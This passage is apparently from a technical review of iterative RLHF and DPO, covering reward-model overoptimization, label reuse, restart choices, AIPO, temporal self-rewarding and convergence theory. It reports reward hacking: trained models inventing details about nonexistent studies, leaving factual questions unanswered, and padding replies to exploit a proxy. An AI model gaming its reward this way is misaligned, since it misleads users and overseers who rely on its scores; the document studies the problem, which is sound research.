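1. The current model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marks the better one.
2. A new proxy, which starts from the same checkpoint in every round, learns from the labels.
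3. The language model trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO).

PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable while limiting how much the model can change in one step. The team measured both rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran nearly every design with eight random seeds and one design with four.

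The judge is therefore trained in every round on new labels for the latest answers. Most of the iterative DPO runs described so far kept the reward model frozen, and Mutual-Taught retrained its judge without new labels.

In the first round, the gold reward rose, then collapsed and fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. When the team kept all the labels and restarted the language model from its supervised version each time, the gap between proxy and gold narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given divergence rose. However, averages do not show the whole mismatch. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which drifted apart again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

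### Which labels to keep

Wolf and colleagues trained each new proxy on the newest 1,000 labels, on all labels so far, or on a sample drawn equally from every round and no larger than a single round's set. Using all labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was ahead from the second round. The sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone. All three methods prevented the collapse that occurred in the first round at high divergence.

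By the fourth round, a proxy that keeps the labels from every round has four times as many as the others. The mixed sample covers the same rounds without the extra labels, and it gained little, so most of the advantage probably comes from the number of labels. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of any size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, twice what Wolf and colleagues used in their first round. Part of the improvement over rounds may therefore come from relieving a shortage of labels. Wolf and colleagues don't report a single round with 4,000 labels, which would have tested this.

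### Combining reward models from different rounds

Combining the proxies might be a more efficient way to reuse old information. The team tried averaging the scores of all proxies so far (an ensemble), taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization) and averaging the proxies' weights into a single model. Suppose an answer exploits a mistake in one of three proxies and gets scores of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The ensemble gives it 1.3, while worst-case optimization gives it 0.4, which removes the incentive to exploit the mistake.

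With proxies of 70 million parameters, the ensemble and the weight average did about as well as the newest proxy alone, and neither matched a proxy trained on all labels. With 160 million, the ensemble and worst-case optimization improved substantially and approached the proxy trained on all labels by the fourth round. Both must run every earlier proxy on every answer during training, whereas weight averaging needs only one model. Keeping the labels makes reward-model training longer each round but requires running only one proxy.

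### Where each round starts

The language model can begin a round from the supervised model, from the end of the previous round, or from a point in between. The in-between method averages weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest model. The KL penalty in a continuing run measures change from the start of the current round, so it does not pull the model back towards the supervised model. The same is true of iterative DPO when it resets its reference model.

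Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. In the comparison that sampled labels equally from every round, the restarted model improved each round. The continuing model overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Interpolation improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. It did better with the larger proxy, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might catch up with restarting after more rounds. The continuing model clearly failed, but it had only the small sampled label sets and might have done better with all the labels.

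Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety. After long training the model writes nearly the same kind of answer each time, which leaves later rounds little to select from. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism more precisely, using larger models. The experiment continued training six overoptimized models of 1.7 billion parameters with edited versions of the reward model. A trait such as the number of headings changed roughly in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among answers to the same prompt. A forecast based on this covariance got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across the six models, and it explained 82% of the change after 200 steps.

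A trait that barely varies across a model's answers can have only a small covariance with the reward. If half of the answers to a prompt end with an unnecessary summary, the variance of this trait is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 99% do, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. A new reward model that penalizes summaries would then at first remove them about 25 times more slowly than when half of the answers have them. Restarting from the supervised model brings back the answers without summaries.

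The same experiment suggests that a short test of a repaired reward model can mislead. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much they changed the gap between proxy and gold reward. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

### The plateau after three rounds

Gains shrank with each round and levelled off after the third for most designs. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every design. Wolf and colleagues present the gold scores as curves, so it is hard to compare the exact size of the last gain with the spread between seeds. They describe the restarting designs as still improving in later rounds, but more slowly. This slowdown is milder than the falls in several runs with a frozen or self-trained judge.

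This plateau has a different explanation from those in self-rewarding runs, where the judge can saturate, as it did in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Here the labels were correct by definition and the judge was always new. As the proxy approaches the gold model, less error remains for the next round to correct. A 70-million-parameter proxy also can't represent everything a model a hundred times its size rewards, however many rounds are run. Each round also restarts from the supervised model and has the same 6,000 steps to improve on it, which limits the gains.

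### Larger simulations

None of the 2026 simulations described here repeats the full comparison of labels, reward models and restarts, but several test parts of it on larger models.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They simulated the raters with a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Their "periodic" version keeps all labels and retrains both its own reward model and the language model from their starting points after every 25,600 prompts, or about eight times over 200,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues found this design the most robust. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods improve the results, but that the repeated restarts then require too much computation.

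Their online version continues from the latest language model and updates both models after every 64 prompts. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small constant to every training signal prevented this. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. The signal for an answer is its estimated chance of beating a rival, minus one half, so a chance of 0.7 gives the answer +0.2 and the rival −0.2. A constant of 0.01 changes these to +0.21 and −0.19, so on balance training slightly favours whatever the model has just written.

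With this change and a rule for choosing informative pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same result as 200,000 labels used in a single offline round. Continuing from the latest model can therefore work if the steps are small and the judge keeps receiving new labels. The failure in the smaller study followed rounds of 6,000 steps, each against a fixed proxy.

How far training goes also matters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for a single round and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gold reward stopped rising but hardly fell, which they attribute to a KL penalty that kept the models near their starting point. Their penalty coefficient was 50 times that of Wolf and colleagues, though its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. At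 a KL divergence of 200 nats, answers of at most 256 tokens are on average at least twice as probable per token as under the supervised model. A practical run that stops much earlier may never reach the point where a continuing model can no longer recover.

Their experiment also shows what kind of quality can be missing. Two proxies each agreed with the gold model on 79.8% of held-out pairs, but training against them produced opposite habits. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or towns in at least 97% of test questions. Models trained against the Llama proxy left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on which language model was trained, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

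### When a retrained judge fails again

The simulations suggest that new labels repair a reward model gradually, and in two other experiments the repair was incomplete. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout, but the score on MindEval, an outside benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

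The team then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a good reply with one that showed a known exploit. During training against the retrained reward model, the language model's MindEval score rose and then fell again, mostly because it had picked up different habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test would not have predicted the outcome. The study had no gold model and tested only one repair, but it used a far larger language model than the other simulations.

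Retraining might entrench errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary iterative training does not account for how the language model's answers shape the next reward model. In a small numerical problem with a known true reward, training first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. This happened more often when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, which is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger proxies helped.

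They also tested a correction on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The correction favours answers whose lead over a reference answer grew when the reward model was retrained, and penalizes those whose lead shrank, since a shrinking lead suggests that the old score was too high. The corrected model won 242 comparisons with the uncorrected one, lost 201 and tied 374. This advantage is small, and the comparison does not show whether the uncorrected model had collapsed.

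A repaired reward may also work only for a limited amount of training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers trained small control programs from scratch on repaired rewards. The new programs performed almost optimally in traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring, but the glucose program got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

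### From PPO to iterative DPO

DPO also overoptimizes. Experiments described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) show that this can happen before the end of the first pass over the data. But the survey's evidence covers only single rounds, and Wolf and colleagues' ranking of starting points still needs to be tested with DPO.

Most iterative DPO work continues from the latest model, the starting point that did worst in the simulation. It also often lacks the fresh labels that made the other designs work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Llama 3, like *RLHF Workflow*, relied on a reward model trained in advance. The first iterative DPO run at Meta was closer to the robust design, since it restarted from the supervised model and trained on old and new pairs together.

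Iterative DPO has nevertheless produced gains for two or three rounds in many studies. A typical round is short, often one pass over the pairs, and researchers often keep the best checkpoint, so the next round may start before the gold reward has fallen. Many of the reward models also have 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models overoptimize less. Their results on the language model's size are more reassuring for the small simulations, though they tested only two sizes. With 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar.

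### The gold model is itself a model

Simulations can measure overoptimization because they treat a gold model's scores as the true reward, but this ignores any difference between those scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their design, because real raters can choose answers that only appear to meet their intentions. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models both overrate confident prose, training can exploit this error while both scores rise, and the simulation will count the result as an improvement.

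*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reduces this risk by averaging two gold models built on different model families and checking them with judges from other families. Wolf and colleagues relied on a single gold model. Two Gemma judges agreed with the averaged gold reward on about 86% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. Only human ratings of the answers from successive rounds could reveal an error shared by all these models.

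## What happens to the training pairs from round to round

Gains shrink even when a program grades every answer, so a biased judge can't be the only cause. Several teams have looked for another cause in the preference pairs. In most designs, one model writes both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the two may become more alike as the model improves, leaving DPO with less to learn from.

### Answers from one model are much alike

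*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of preference pairs. One set used answers from UltraFeedback, which were written by many models. In the other, Mistral 7B Instruct wrote both answers in each pair. The paper measured the similarity of the two answers in each pair with a sentence-embedding model and computed each answer's probability under Mistral.

| | Answers from other models | The model's own answers |
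|---|---|---|
| Similarity of chosen and rejected | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability per token, chosen | −1.140 | −0.268 |
| Log-probability per token, rejected | −1.927 | −0.271 |

A value of −0.27 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 76%, and −1.927 to about 15%. Mistral already assigned much lower probability to the other models' rejected answers than to their chosen ones, but it assigned almost the same probability to its own chosen and rejected answers.

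This similarity did not make the pairs worse for a single round of training. The team trained Mistral on 60,000 pairs of each kind, all ranked by the comparison model PairRM. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.8% with other models' answers from UltraFeedback, 23.7% with Mistral's own answers, and 26.0% when a model also generated the prompts. The source of the answers mattered more than the judge here, since using GPT-4 instead of PairRM to rank the UltraFeedback answers gave 20.4%. However, training on its own answers made Mistral wordier. Its answers averaged 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623.

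### The same data in more rounds

Shen and colleagues then split a fixed total number of pairs over different numbers of rounds. Using more rounds with fewer pairs per round led to a higher peak and more stable training. Very small rounds added little, so they settled on 20,000 pairs per round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO.

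The extra rounds lengthened the answers considerably. Each round samples from a model whose answers the previous round has already lengthened, so the growth compounds. At 15% a round, answers would be 75% longer after four rounds. Stronger starting models generally had less of this problem under plain DPO, but two versions of Mistral 7B had it severely. Shen and colleagues warn that this growth can eventually stop further rounds from helping.

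### The loss in AIPO

The researchers explain that similar answers are hard for PairRM to rank, but DPO still forces the model to separate them. They suspect this makes the updates too strong and pushes the model towards long, uninformative answers.

Their remedy adds two terms to DPO. Write s for the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. DPO's margin is then β × (s under the model in training − s under the reference model), the same quantity as β × (C − R). AIPO uses

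loss = −log σ( β × (s_model − (1 + α) × s_ref) ) + λ × (−log-probability of the chosen answer / its length in tokens)

In the agreement term, α × s_ref, s_ref is positive when the reference model and the judge prefer the same answer, and the model must then separate the two answers further to reach the same loss. When they disagree, s_ref is negative and the pair gets less weight.

Suppose a prompt has one answer of 300 tokens and one of 400, and the reference model gives both a log-probability of −0.27 per token, for totals of −81 and −108. Suppose also that training runs with β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, which are among the settings the team tried. At the start of a round the model equals the reference model, so plain DPO would give this pair a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5 whichever answer was preferred.

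- If the judge chose the shorter answer, s_ref = 27. The margin is −0.1 × 0.05 × 27 = −0.135, the preference loss is 0.763 and the weight is 0.534.
- If the judge chose the longer answer, s_ref = −27. The margin is 0.135, the preference loss is 0.628 and the weight is 0.466.

The likelihood term adds 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 in both cases. The pair therefore counts about 14% more when the shorter answer wins, which mildly discourages length. This isn't a pure length penalty, because the agreement term depends on an answer's probability, which other things besides length can lower. One drawback is that the loss gives less weight to pairs where the judge prefers an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, and these pairs may provide the most useful corrections.

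The likelihood term comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. With the agreement term alone, both answers lost probability during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) suggests that such drops occur because the two answers share a prompt and much of their vocabulary, so an update that lowers the probability of one can also lower that of the other. Adding the likelihood term to plain DPO made little difference, but adding it to the agreement version clearly improved scores at a given answer length.

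Controlling length can have other drawbacks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, found that DPO with a length penalty did worse than plain DPO, especially on mathematics and coding, where hard problems need long answers.

### AIPO on larger models, and PairRM against self-judging

Shen and colleagues tuned the loss on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and reused the settings elsewhere. They report each model's best round, chosen by Arena-Hard score.

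| Model trained with AIPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.1% | 56.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Mistral Large | 67.8% | 81.6% |

On Llama 3 8B, AIPO scored higher than SPPO on AlpacaEval 2, where SPPO scored 38.8%, and tied with it on Arena-Hard at 34.0%. Mistral Large trained with AIPO scored about the same on Arena-Hard as the best closed models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o at 79.2%. The comparison omits the larger models' scores before training and after each round, so it doesn't show how much AIPO improved them or whether the gains had levelled off.

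Shen and colleagues found PairRM a better judge than the model itself after one round of DPO on Mistral 7B with 60,000 prompts. Mistral reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% and an Arena-Hard score of 18.8% with PairRM, 21.0% and 14.5% when it applied the five-point rubric to its own answers, and 20.5% and 13.9% when the larger Mixtral 8x7B applied the rubric. Shen and colleagues don't mention training either language model to judge, and such training made a large difference for Yuan and colleagues. What appears to be the same PairRM setup scored 17.6% on Arena-Hard in the earlier comparison of answer sources, so repeat runs can differ by a point or more. The test ran for only one round, so we can't tell from it which judge would have plateaued sooner.

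### A four-round replication of self-rewarding

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended self-rewarding to four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and examined the pairs in each round. The model was first given supervised training on 5,000 answered prompts and 1,871 worked judgements by GPT-4o. In each round, it then wrote seven answers to each of about 5,000 new prompts and scored them on the five-point rubric. GPT-4o was the benchmark judge.

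| | After warm-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 5.96% | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| Average length on AlpacaEval 2 | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |

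The length-controlled gains were 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points. The standard error of a score near 20% is about 1.4 points, so the third round's gain is within the noise and the fourth's might be. The Arena-Hard score fell by 0.6 points in the last round, but its 95% interval is about ±1.3 points. Gains shrank after the second round, but the evidence that scores declined is weak.

Over the same rounds, the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o-mini rescore both answers in each pair, so that changes in the model's own judging would not affect the result. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

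Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to falling variety in the model's answers, which also occurred in the runs with answer keys. But GPT-4o-mini rescored only the answers that the model had picked as its best and worst. If the model became worse at judging its answers, the gap between its picks would shrink even if the seven answers were as varied as before. Rescoring all seven would have separated the two causes.

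### Why similar pairs give a small gradient

The argument connecting similar pairs to weak training starts from the DPO loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin β × (C − R). When m changes slightly, the loss changes at a rate of −(1 − σ(m)). The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the change in m. Write g for the gradient of an answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. Multiplying the two parts gives

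gradient of the loss = −β × (1 − σ(m)) × (g_chosen − g_rejected)

At the start of a round every pair has a weight of one half, so, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, the first gradient is −β/2 times the difference between the average gradients of the chosen and rejected answers. With β = 0.1 the multiplier has a magnitude of 0.05 for every pair, so any variation between pairs must come from the difference in gradients.

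In a model with only two weights, if the chosen answer's gradient is (10, 1) and the rejected answer's is (10, −1), the difference is (0, 2). The large component they share cancels, so the model learns only from what distinguishes the two answers. If the answers were identical, the difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

The theorem extends this to answers that are merely close. It represents each answer by a vector h of internal features and assumes that g changes smoothly with h. Along the straight line between the two vectors, g changes at some greatest rate C, so

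|g_chosen − g_rejected| ≤ C × |h_chosen − h_rejected|

If C is 3 and the vectors are 0.2 apart, the gradients differ by at most 0.6. The gradient falls to zero as the distance does.

Besides smoothness, the theorem's proof assumes that answers and vectors match one to one, and that the factor converting one kind of probability into the other doesn't depend on the model's weights. The result is best read as an approximation, because discrete texts can't match continuous vectors exactly and the weights being trained also produce the vectors. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gradient. This guarantees a small gradient for nearly identical answers, but doesn't determine how small it is at the similarities that occur in practice. C can differ between pairs and change from round to round.

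Smaller gradients do not necessarily lead to smaller steps. Shen and colleagues, like Fu and Xue, use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps would stay about the same size if all gradients became nine times smaller. The harm would come from noise, because the part of the gradient that consistently points towards better answers would be smaller relative to the accidental differences between pairs.

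Shen and colleagues start from the same observation but conclude nearly the opposite, that similar pairs make the gradient too large. The two claims may concern different factors in the formula. When two answers are hard to separate, the margin grows slowly and the weight stays near one half, so training keeps pushing them apart. But the difference between the two answers' gradients is small. Neither paper measures gradient sizes during training, so the disagreement is unresolved.

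### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* keeps the two answers in each pair distinct by taking them from models at different stages of training. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model and the initial model, the one after supervised training, each write seven answers to every prompt. The current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scored of all 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, a preview of the next round.
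3. The temporary model writes seven answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it replaces it.
4. DPO trains the current model again from where it stood before step 2, this time on the improved pairs. The temporary model is discarded.

Each round of the remedy trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Both used four DPO runs, but the remedy sampled 50% more answers in total.

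| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | After warm-up | Self-rewarding, rounds 1 to 4 | Remedy, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99% | 3.93%, 2.74%, 2.57%, 3.37% | 4.79%, 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73% | 13.29%, 17.00%, 17.54%, 19.92% | 20.48%, 27.94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96% | 29.42%, 33.51%, 33.14%, 35.57% | 30.33%, 38.70% |

The remedy helped most at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it beat ordinary self-rewarding by 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its lead on Arena-Hard, 40.1% to 38.9%, was within the noise. Ordinary self-rewarding at this size was still improving on Arena-Hard in its last round, from 34.8% to 38.9%. Neither method achieved much at 3 billion parameters. The remedy's uncorrected win rate at that size rose from 5.71% to 8.20% in the second round while its length-controlled rate fell, which suggests that the answers mostly got longer. Wang and colleagues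 acknowledge that the remedy helps only if self-rewarding already works at least a little, because it amplifies an existing improvement.

An ablation on the 8B model removed the temporary model but kept the initial model as a source of rejected answers. This version scored 14.35%, 20.96%, 24.75% and 25.73% over four rounds. When both versions had four DPO runs, the temporary model added only 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, so most of the advantage over self-rewarding came from the initial model's rejected answers.

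The ablation table lists the full remedy's first-round score as 24.08%, but the main results and two appendix tables give 20.48%. All the other first-round figures agree, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The second round added 7.5 points if the lower figure is right and 3.9 if the higher one is, which changes the shape of the curve.

Two rounds are too few to show whether the full remedy avoids a plateau, but there are hints that it doesn't. The version without the temporary model gained only 1.0 point on AlpacaEval 2 in its fourth round, though it gained 2.0 on Arena-Hard. On Mistral 7B, the full remedy's score fell from 32.11% to 30.58% in its second round, a drop of about one standard error. The conference abstract of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* mentions benefits for online reinforcement learning in mathematics but gives no figures.

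*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* describes what can happen if rejected answers always come from the first model. In the runs that continued from the latest model, the previous round's answer was always chosen and the first model's always rejected, with no judge comparing their quality. Personality traits introduced at the start grew stronger and became extreme in some runs. In one representative run, the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle, and replies had turned into strings of brief, repetitive statements. Throughout, the pairs gave the model a strong signal to be less like the first model. Wang and colleagues use a judge, which should restrain this tendency as long as its scores remain informative.

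### Stagnation with a fixed set of chosen answers

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, studied SPIN, in which the chosen answers always come from a fixed dataset and the rejected ones from the current model. After the first round on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the log-probabilities of the model's answers barely changed between rounds. They also remained far from those of the chosen answers, whereas SPIN's theory predicts that the two kinds of answer will eventually match.

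Yang and colleagues identified two causes. One is mislabelled pairs. In each round, GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as good as or better than the dataset's, but SPIN always labels the model's answer as the rejected one. In one example, a prompt asks for a review of a recent clothing purchase. The dataset's answer is that it cannot buy clothes, while the model praises a blouse it never bought. Yang and colleagues count this as a case where the model did better. Someone who cares about honesty might disagree, so the 30% figure depends partly on the judging criteria.

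Yang and colleagues propose the other cause, which is nearly the reverse of Wang and colleagues'. They argue that the chosen and rejected answers are too easy to tell apart, so the loss is small from the start and the model changes little. As described, this can't be right for the first step of a round, when every margin is zero, but it can hold later in the round. An easy pair's weight drops to about 0.05 once its margin reaches 3, and each of their rounds makes three passes over the data.

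The DNPO method has GPT-4o-mini decide which answer in each pair is better. It also adds random noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer and trains the noise to make the pair harder. If the noise lowers the reference model's log-probability for a rejected answer from −100 to −110, R is 10 instead of 0 at the start of the round. With a coefficient of 0.1, the margin falls from 0 to −1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31, and the pair's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

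| Average accuracy on six standard benchmarks | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SPIN | 51.4% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DNPO | 51.4% | 51.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr 7B, SPIN | 58.7% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

Both methods use plain SPIN in the first round. On Zephyr, DNPO reached 60.4% in the second round and 61.2% by the end. The gaps between methods are small relative to sampling error, which is probably around 0.4 points on these averages, so DNPO's steady rise is more convincing than any single gain. In an ablation of the second Zephyr round, adding noise alone gave 60.2%, correcting labels alone gave 59.7%, and doing both gave 60.4%. The benefits of the two changes therefore overlap, and noise seems to help at least as much as better labels.

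### Similar pairs, longer answers or a weak judge

Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence. The strongest evidence for the similar-pairs explanation is that using old rejected answers raised the 8B model's fourth-round score from 19.92% to 25.73% with the same kind of judge. But self-written pairs also beat the more varied UltraFeedback pairs in Shen and colleagues' experiments, so similarity alone is not harmful. Pairs need to differ in something the model can still learn, and many of the differences between models' answers may be ones it can't use.

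Length growth poorly explains the shrinking gains in the replication, because answers grew by 35% in the first two rounds and by only 5% in the last two, when the gains were smallest. Length growth explains much better why different measures give different results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ 13B, a separate model built for judging, the remedy's uncorrected win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40% in the second round, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%.

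Using AutoJ 13B as the judge also tests the weak-judge explanation. After four rounds, ordinary self-rewarding with this judge had reached 13.8% on Arena-Hard and was still rising, compared with 8.8% for self-judging. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled scores ended almost equal, at 19.59% and 19.92%. The stronger judge improved some results but did not produce steady gains on every measure.

Fu and Xue tested the effect of wrong labels in a three-round experiment. They varied the share of pairs with swapped labels and measured how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each model to the SFT model.

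| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Starting from the SFT model's 50%, the three rounds gained 8.2, 3.8 and 1.9 points when the reward model's labels were left unaltered, so the gain roughly halved each round. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, performance fell in the third round. On this evidence, wrong labels turn the shrinking gains into losses, but something else makes the gains shrink. When Fu and Xue instead used a weighted average of all the earlier models as the reference model, the third round reached 70.8% with clean labels and 68.4% with 10% swapped. Part of the problem is therefore the choice of reference model.

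The shrinking also appears outside chat. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of iterative DPO to train a model to describe another model's internal activations in words. The trained model's accuracy improved a lot in the first few rounds and little after that. Individual descriptions became more repetitive with every round, but descriptions of different inputs stayed distinct, so the model had not collapsed into a single stock answer.

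Similar pairs and wrong labels are probably related problems. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge that ranks two answers correctly 73% of the time when they differ by one point would do so only 53% of the time if the gap shrank ninefold. The ninefold figure comes from rubric scores on a different scale, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a judge that was good enough in the first round could supply nearly random labels by the fourth without becoming any worse. An outside judge would face the same difficulty, though switching to one can delay the failure of the labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* found that a separate preference model classified generated answers more accurately than the preferences implied by a DPO-trained model. Restoring the difference between the answers would make ranking easier for either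 kind of judge.

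## What mathematical guarantees say about more rounds

Few of the experiments ran beyond six rounds, so they can't show what repeated training eventually leads to. A mathematical model can describe any number of rounds, but it has to simplify the language model, the judge or both. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers what it calls the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding training, and concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

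### A model rewarded for its own confidence

In each round of the analysis, the current model writes two answers to each of n prompts. The reward for an answer is the log-probability the current model gives it, so the model never writes a judgement or applies a rubric. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with coefficient β, for moving away from the current model. The reference model therefore resets to the current model each round, as in most iterative DPO.

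In the proof, one round of perfect training raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β = 1 and the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring and rescaling gives about 66%, 24% and 11%, and two more rounds bring A to 87% and then 98%. This exact update never changes which answer is most likely, so if B is correct, the model becomes almost certain of a wrong answer.

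### One update from a poor start

The paper measures a model's quality by its condition number, κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. κ is 4 if that probability is 25% for every prompt, and 1 if the model is completely certain.

The first theorem concerns a single update and counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For any algorithm there is some hard case in which the share of failures is at least about

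√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate models) / n)

where κ₀ is the seed model's condition number. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000 give a failure rate of at least 10%.

In the hard case, one of 1,000 possible answers has a probability of 0.2% and the others have about 0.1% each, so finding the most likely answer takes many samples. Most prompts in this case also give no information about which answer that is.

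### The bound for many rounds

The main theorem limits the failure rate after T rounds. Failure now means that the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ, for any chosen δ between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the failure rate is at most

1/(γ × δ × √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the two most likely responses. The theorem also assumes that the ideal updated model is among the candidates and that β is at most about 1/√n.

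Only the second term in the brackets depends on the seed model, and it shrinks by a constant factor each round. The first term remains no matter how many rounds follow. Multiplied by the factor in front of the brackets, it leaves an error of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the prompts per round halves that error.

As a toy example of the same pattern, suppose 40 points of the failure rate depend on where training starts and halve each round, while another 10 points stay fixed.

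| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-dependent part | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Fixed floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 11.25% |
| Gain over previous round | – | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

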